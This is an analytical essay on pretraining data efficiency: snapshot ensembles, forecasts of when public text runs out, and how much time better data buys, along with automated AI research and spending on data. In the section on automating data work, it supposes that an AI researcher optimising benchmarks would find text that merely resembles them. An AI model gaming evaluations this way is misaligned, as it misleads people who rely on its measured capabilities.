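Training each member of an ensemble from scratch wastes compute, because every member has to learn the basics again. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) instead collected members from a few long runs. They trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters on only 100 million tokens of FineWeb and divided each run into cycles of two epochs. The learning rate starts each cycle high, which pushes the model away from its previous solution, then falls so that the model can settle into a new one. Weight decay rises as the learning rate falls. They saved a copy of the model, called a snapshot, at the end of each cycle, so two runs of 64 cycles each gave 128 snapshots.

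After the first few cycles, each new snapshot also learns from the one before it. The training program minimises

(1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × T² × distance from the previous snapshot's predictions

with α = 0.45. T is a temperature that smooths both sets of predictions before the program compares them. The text shows only which token came next, but the previous snapshot's probabilities also show which other tokens were plausible. Finally, the program assigns weights to the snapshots by testing their combined predictions on about 132,000 tokens kept out of training. It often picks snapshots that are mediocre alone but correct the errors of others.

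Mandal and colleagues convert losses into amounts of text using a reference curve from nanochat models trained on 100 million to 2 billion tokens. The last three rows of the table show their multipliers. The values in the first two rows come from applying the same method to losses they report for ordinary training.

| Training on 100 million tokens | Loss | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary epoch | 3.802 | 2.3 |
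| Four ordinary epochs | 3.365 | 4.0 |
| Eight separate models, 256 epochs in total | 3.048 | 10.0 |
| q0, 256 epochs in total | 3.003 | 12.0 |
| q0, 960 epochs in total | 2.987 | 12.9 |

A single ordinary epoch scores 2.3×, so the reference models must have been trained poorly on the smallest corpus, and this weak baseline inflates every figure in the table. Most of the remaining gain comes from using a plain ensemble. At the same number of epochs, the new method raises the multiplier from 10 to 12. Its clearer advantage is speed, since it matches the plain ensemble's loss after about 56 epochs instead of 256.

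On three benchmarks of science questions and everyday reasoning, the plain ensemble reached 12.2×, q0 reached 14.2×, and the 960-epoch version reached 16×. The last two differ by only 0.27 percentage points in average accuracy, while the standard error on each test is about 1 point, and the 960-epoch version did worse on one of the three tests. The results confirm that the gain in loss carries over to test scores, but the benchmarks are too noisy to distinguish 14× from 16×.

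By the usual formula, 256 epochs take about 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP. The true figure is probably more than twice that, because each token passes through ten of the network's thirty layers five times, and the previous snapshot also has to make predictions. By the same formula, training a model of this size once on 1.2 billion fresh tokens would take about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, so the method uses at least 21 times as much compute to make up for the missing text. Running the finished ensemble also takes one prediction per snapshot. Mandal and colleagues suggest distilling it into a single model but did not try this.

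### Better use of data and better data

These training methods change how much a model learns from any text, including text from 2019, but they don't make the text itself more valuable. If an ensemble makes every corpus worth four times as many tokens, a new corpus that was worth three times as much as an old one is still worth three times as much. Counting the fourfold gain as data progress would mistake an improvement in training for an improvement in the text.

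The separation isn't perfect, since a method may help one corpus more than another. Kim et al. and Mandal et al. each used a single filtered web corpus in their main experiments, so their results can't show whether the same methods would help older, noisier text as much.

Rewriting is harder to classify because it produces new text, but a model from 2026 can rewrite pages from either 2019 or 2025. Comparing Nemotron-CC, which is partly rewritten text, with an older corpus in its original form therefore combines the gains from better pages, better filtering and a rewriter that did not exist when the older corpus came out. Rewriting both corpora with the same model and prompts would separate the rewriter's gain from the other two.

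## What the estimates imply for future scaling

Forecasts of when developers will run out of text compare the amount people have written with the amount each new generation of models trains on. The best-known forecast comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they revised heavily in 2024. In the revised forecast, the usable stock of public, human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, and models will have trained on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Better text can push that date back, but by less than Patel and Han's 12× figure seems to imply.

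### From web pages to 300 trillion tokens

Villalobos and colleagues start with the size of Google's index, which they estimate at 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. A page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text on average, and they assume four bytes per token. Multiplying the central figures gives

250 billion × 7,000 / 4 = 438 trillion tokens

The paper's own median is 510 trillion, because it comes from simulating the whole range of each input, and some of those ranges are lopsided. The 95% interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, mostly because nobody knows how many pages there are.

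As a check, they also estimated how much text internet users upload. The estimate is 180 to 500 trillion tokens for 2024 and about 3,100 trillion for all years combined. That total includes pages that search engines can't reach, so they treat it as an upper bound.

The team then makes two adjustments. The first is for quality. They judge that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without hurting their models much, partly because of an experiment by Marion and colleagues (2023) in which models did best after training on half of the deduplicated text. The second is for repetition. From Muennighoff and colleagues' work, they take the most that repeated passes can add to be a factor of between 3 and 15, then lower the top of that range to 5 because developers rarely train for many epochs. With the geometric midpoints of both ranges,

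510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.9 = about 400 trillion effective tokens

The paper's main chart shows the same figure. In its summary, Epoch AI, where Villalobos works, estimates the stock at roughly 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The summary gives the gain from repetition as 2 to 5×, which would account for the lower number.

The two adjustments nearly cancel, so the effective stock looks almost as large as the raw one. But only about 100 trillion of those tokens are unique, and the rest are repeats.

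The allowance for repetition still looks reasonable. Chai and Xiong found that training for about 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter is worth 3.3 times the unique text. The allowance for quality is more generous than current practice. DCLM-Baseline keeps about 7% of English web text, and an equally strict filter in every language would leave about 38 trillion unique tokens out of the 510 trillion.

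### The forecast and the training sets of 2025

To project demand, Villalobos and colleagues average two methods. One extends the past trend. Across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, training sets grew 2.4× a year, and the largest had reached about 10 trillion tokens. The other starts from projected compute, C, and assumes 20 tokens per parameter. Since C = 6ND and N = D/20,

D = √(20C/6)

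In the combined projection, a training dataset becomes as large as the stock of text in 2028 (80% interval: 2026 to 2032), in a run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

This forecast has changed before. In 2022 the team expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2024. They had counted only about 10 trillion tokens of it, because they assumed that half had to come from books, papers and other curated sources. Later work showed that well-filtered web text could outperform curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold. It also showed that models could train on the same text several times, which raised the estimate by another factor of 2 to 5.

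Demand has changed too. Epoch AI now puts the growth of training sets at 3.7× a year. The largest disclosed sets in its table, which ends in August 2025, are 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3, 30 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 and 23 trillion for Zhipu's GLM 4.5. (The table also gives 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. That looks like a figure worked back from the model's compute and its roughly 5 billion active parameters, so it may include repeated text and post-training.)

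Starting from Qwen3's 36 trillion in April 2025, the date of full use depends on both the growth rate and the size of the stock:

| Growth of training sets | 100 trillion | 300 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7× a year | early 2026 | late 2026 | late 2027 |
| 2.4× a year | mid-2026 | autumn 2027 | early 2029 |
| 2× a year | autumn 2026 | spring 2028 | early 2030 |

On the fastest trend, the largest models should be training on about 300 trillion tokens now. The little evidence from 2026 suggests far less. Upstage trained on a selection of 10 trillion tokens. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^26 FLOP is enough to train on only 18 trillion tokens. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread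 on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters and trained on 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion in total.

The largest disclosed training sets in the table's latest entries also grew more slowly than 3.7× a year. Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, and Qwen3 used 2.4 times as many a year later, which exactly matches the older trend. If compute grows fourfold a year and the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same, training sets should only double each year, because their size grows with the square root of compute. For them to grow 3.7× a year, compute would have to grow faster or the number of tokens per parameter would have to keep rising.

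Mohri and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs so far used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A compute-optimal run on 300 trillion tokens would need 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, or 54 times as much. If compute grows fourfold each year, reaching that level would take nearly three years. Training runs would then use all 300 trillion tokens in late 2029, somewhat later than the median forecast but well within its range.

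### Small models trained for a long time

That date assumes 20 tokens per parameter, but most developers train smaller models on more text because small models are cheaper to run. Epoch AI's records list 39 tokens per parameter for Llama 3.1 405B, 214 for Llama 3 70B, and 554 for Qwen2.5 32B.

At a fixed compute budget, raising the ratio of training text to model parameters k-fold multiplies the text needed by √k. Villalobos and colleagues consider a fivefold increase reasonable, which would require 2.2 times as much text and lead developers to use up the stock about a year earlier. In Epoch AI's simple model of a developer's revenues and costs, the most profitable ratio could be as much as 100 times the compute-optimal one. A training run would then need ten times as much text, and developers were forecast to use up the stock in 2025.

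Mixture-of-experts models raise the ratio of training tokens to active parameters further, because their training compute depends only on the active parameters. Qwen3's largest model has 22 billion active parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 1,600 per active parameter. Its training took 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train a model on about 4 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need about 370 trillion tokens at Qwen3's ratio, more than the whole estimated stock, compared with 41 trillion at 20 tokens per parameter.

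A developer could exhaust the stock of text with today's compute, but whether it does is partly a commercial decision. A developer short of text can train a larger model on less of it, then pay more to run the model. Repeated text is also more useful when training is long. Chai and Xiong found that 10.6 epochs at 300 tokens per parameter increase a corpus's effective size 5.8-fold.

### How much time better text buys

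Suppose every token becomes q times as valuable at once, while the demand for effective tokens keeps growing by a factor of g each year. The stock then lasts longer by

delay = ln q / ln g

A 12-fold gain with 3.7× growth buys ln 12 / ln 3.7 = 2.48/1.31 = 1.9 years. Slower growth stretches the delay:

| One-off gain | Growth of 3.7× a year | 2.4× a year | 2× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.5 years | 0.8 years | 1.0 years |
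| 3× | 0.8 years | 1.3 years | 1.6 years |
| 6× | 1.4 years | 2.0 years | 2.6 years |
| 12× | 1.9 years | 2.8 years | 3.6 years |

Even a very large gain buys only a few years, because demand grows exponentially.

Adding these 1.9 years to the forecast of 2028 would be wrong, though, because Patel and Han measured progress from 2019 to 2025, and most of that is already in the forecast's starting point. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens are 2025 text, selected with 2025 methods. The 12× improvement would have postponed the date in a forecast made in 2019 from 2019 text, but only further improvement can postpone the date in today's forecast.

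If the value of text keeps rising by a factor of p each year, the time left is

ln(stock / current training set) / (ln g − ln p)

Data progress extends the life of the text stock much more when demand grows slowly. If the stock is 300 trillion tokens and a training set of 36 trillion grows 3.7× a year, the stock lasts 1.6 years from April 2025 without data progress and 2.4 years with progress at 51% a year, the rate in Patel and Han's experiment. If the training set grows 2.4× a year, the stock lasts 2.4 years without progress and 4.6 years with it.

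A second mistake is to count filtering twice. The stock of 300 trillion tokens already excludes 60 to 90% of deduplicated web text, so a stricter filter would make each remaining token more valuable but shrink the stock. DCLM-Baseline's classifier left its pool with about 29% of its original value. Applying that classifier to the whole stock would mean reaching full use almost a year sooner at 3.7× growth. Filtering would still save compute, which is why developers use such filters while text is plentiful.

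The 3.75× gain from Kim and colleagues' best ensemble also includes the value of many repeated passes, so it should multiply the roughly 100 trillion unique tokens, not the 300 trillion figure that already includes repetition.

Anything the estimate leaves out can properly count as an addition to the stock. Better extraction could recover usable text from pages that developers now throw away. Rewriting could also raise the value of the text they keep, since rewritten text beat fresh web text in some small experiments.

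The formula also assumes that developers respond to better text by using less of it. If a new token is worth q old ones at every scale, the compute-optimal training set for a given budget shrinks by a factor of √q. A q of 12 would then delay full use of the available text by only about one year for a developer whose compute grows on schedule. In the comparison of BETR with other filters, however, the best number of tokens per parameter was nearly the same for every filter. If that holds in general, developers will use as much text as before and run out on the same date, but with better models, so the date of full use would be a poor measure of what data progress is worth.

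### Whether curation will stall

Patel and Han worry that curation uses up a finite resource. A developer can only improve a fixed body of text so far. If rewritten and other synthetic text doesn't extend that text much, pretraining would lose its main source of progress. They present this as an open question and say they have no particular reason to expect it, since they didn't test synthetic text.

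Villalobos and colleagues doubted data selection from the start, calling its gains modest. They cite one experiment in which pruning helped less than tripling the dataset and another in which it was worth about 20% more text. These gains are much smaller than Patel and Han's 12×, but they come from a further round of selection on text that was already fairly clean, whereas the 12× covers six years of changes. If the remaining gains from selection are typically this modest, progress through selection alone will slow.

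There is a strong case that gains from selection will slow. Filters have already gone from keeping a seventh of raw text to keeping a fiftieth, and repeating that step many times would leave too little to train on. Larger models also seem to do better with looser filters, though by Mohri and colleagues' extrapolation, dropping filters altogether would help only at about 10^30 FLOP. The evidence on rewriting is too mixed to say whether its gains will slow.

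If new text ran out, developers could still make progress for a while by training larger models on the same text. Epoch AI calculates that with 300 trillion tokens, this would be worth up to about two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before the gains level off. The constants from the worked example give a similar result. At the compute-optimal model size for 300 trillion tokens, the avoidable loss is 0.023, and an infinitely large model would reduce it to 0.0105. Reaching 0.0105 with unlimited text would take about 80 times as much compute.

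Other sources of data help less than their size suggests. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, which together could triple the raw stock. If data use grows 3.7× a year, tripling the stock would delay its exhaustion by only ten months. Using private messages would also violate people's privacy, and rival companies own different parts of the material. Images and video add perhaps 1,650 trillion tokens' worth, though it is uncertain how well models can learn language from them.

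Paying people to write would cost far too much at this scale. In the team's example, 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Language models produce text far more cheaply. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day by early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. The constraint on synthetic text is therefore whether models can learn anything new from it, rather than its volume.

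### Letting AI do the data work

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told Patel and Han that many past improvements in training text look like the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error. They could try a new filter, train a small model on the result and keep the filter if the scores go up. Data progress might then speed up considerably, rather than slow down, once AI systems do the research.

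Experiments on data suit automation because they need little theory and small models can rank corpora fairly reliably within hours. But an automated researcher draws on the same web as everyone else, and if it optimises benchmark scores, it will also find text that merely resembles the benchmarks, probably faster than people do.

*Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that since August 2026 its model Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development and taken some part in more than 90%. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's internal data that autumn. According to Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and it confidently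 ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. Its researchers think AI's own contribution explains much of the speed-up. The range around the 2× estimate is roughly 1.3 to 3×, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, who adds that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3× for the year.

These findings support Greenblatt's general expectation, but they don't show how much of the gain came from data. Outsiders can't easily find out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. The speed-up may also apply only to well-specified tasks that a program can grade.

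Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, considers what data-driven gains would mean for AI that improves AI. In the usual model, doubling the total research effort to date multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, better AI does enough extra research to bring the next improvement sooner, and progress keeps accelerating without more hardware. If r is below 1, the acceleration dies out. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

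Ho thinks these estimates need correcting in opposite directions. They assume software progress of 3× a year, but he now believes it is closer to 10×, which would roughly double r, by its definition. He also thinks they attribute to research gains that came from training at larger scale, as in Gundlach and colleagues' account of the Transformer. If most progress depends on scale, automated researchers can't make progress much faster than the supply of chips allows.

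A better corpus or practice environment can improve a model without more training compute, so if data drives progress, a limited supply of chips may constrain it less. Ho suggests that better environments alone might be enough for runaway improvement. He adds that gains from data could also depend on scale, and filtering experiments support this, since the best filter changes with model size. Overall, he leans against expecting runaway improvement, but he puts about a 15% chance on five orders of magnitude of software progress within a year.

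*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, argues that the supply of data could limit AI progress. AI can write thousands of mathematics problems, check its own answers and keep those that pass, and it can do much the same with code. Most other work has no such check, so models would need data from people or from real-world use, which arrives at a human pace. The argument is plausible for skills that only practice in the world can teach, but weaker for AI research, most of which is code and measurement.

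### Algorithms, loss and reinforcement learning

Pretraining results are still improving, which suggests that scarce text is not yet holding developers back. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a remarkable acceleration in improvement over the past year or so. Radar Digital cites a METR estimate that since the start of 2026 the loss has fallen four to ten times as fast as it did between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of held-out text, so part of the change could be an artefact.

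The graph can't show whether better text, better methods or larger models caused the fall, and Anthropic's response doesn't settle the matter. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes the loss curve of Anthropic's models. Radar Digital reports that Kaplan attributes the modest compute used to train most of the year's Claude models to rapid algorithmic progress. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, also attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Neither outlet reports how much of the progress came from data and how much from methods. People in the field often use "algorithmic progress" for both, so Kaplan's statement is good evidence that software progress is fast, but it doesn't count against the view that most of that progress comes from data.

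Nesov infers from the loss curves that new pretraining techniques became available in 2026 and were worth about a 3× increase in compute. If that entire gain came from text and acted as a data multiplier, it would delay full use of the available text by less than a year at 3.7× annual growth.

Kaplan's other figures support the view that reinforcement learning now matters more than pretraining text. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of loss with AECI, an index that Anthropic uses to combine many capability tests:

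| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than either but scores only 10 points above GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

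Radar Digital points out that the index scores come from different test set-ups, and an index full of mathematics and coding problems will favour models trained on such problems. Even so, these limits are unlikely to explain all of a 22-point gap at equal loss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the growth rate of Epoch's capability index nearly doubled in April 2024, around the time when leading laboratories turned to reinforcement learning.

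Pretraining may be starting to contribute more to progress again. The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the company's progress in those years came from post-training and, in GPT-4.5's case, size. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. If OpenAI had run out of useful text, one would not expect a sharp improvement after a pause of almost three years. Pretraining and post-training also don't simply compete, since reinforcement learning starts from whatever a model learned in pretraining.

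### What developers spend on data

Spending is another test of whether data has become scarce. In 2024 Epoch AI judged that leading laboratories spent far more on computing than on data, and predicted that the balance would reverse if data became the bottleneck. According to Ho, OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on data-related costs. Data has become much more important than it was when developers mostly downloaded it for free, but both companies probably still spend far more on computing.

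The billions include spending on environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model might have to fix a program or complete a task on a simulated website. No public figures separate this spending from spending on text for pretraining. Even if they did, web text's share would understate its importance, because web text remains almost free to collect. A better guide would be the price developers pay for an extra billion tokens of good new text, compared with the cost of the compute those tokens save. Patel and Han propose estimating the value of data from such spending, but the laboratories haven't published the necessary figures.
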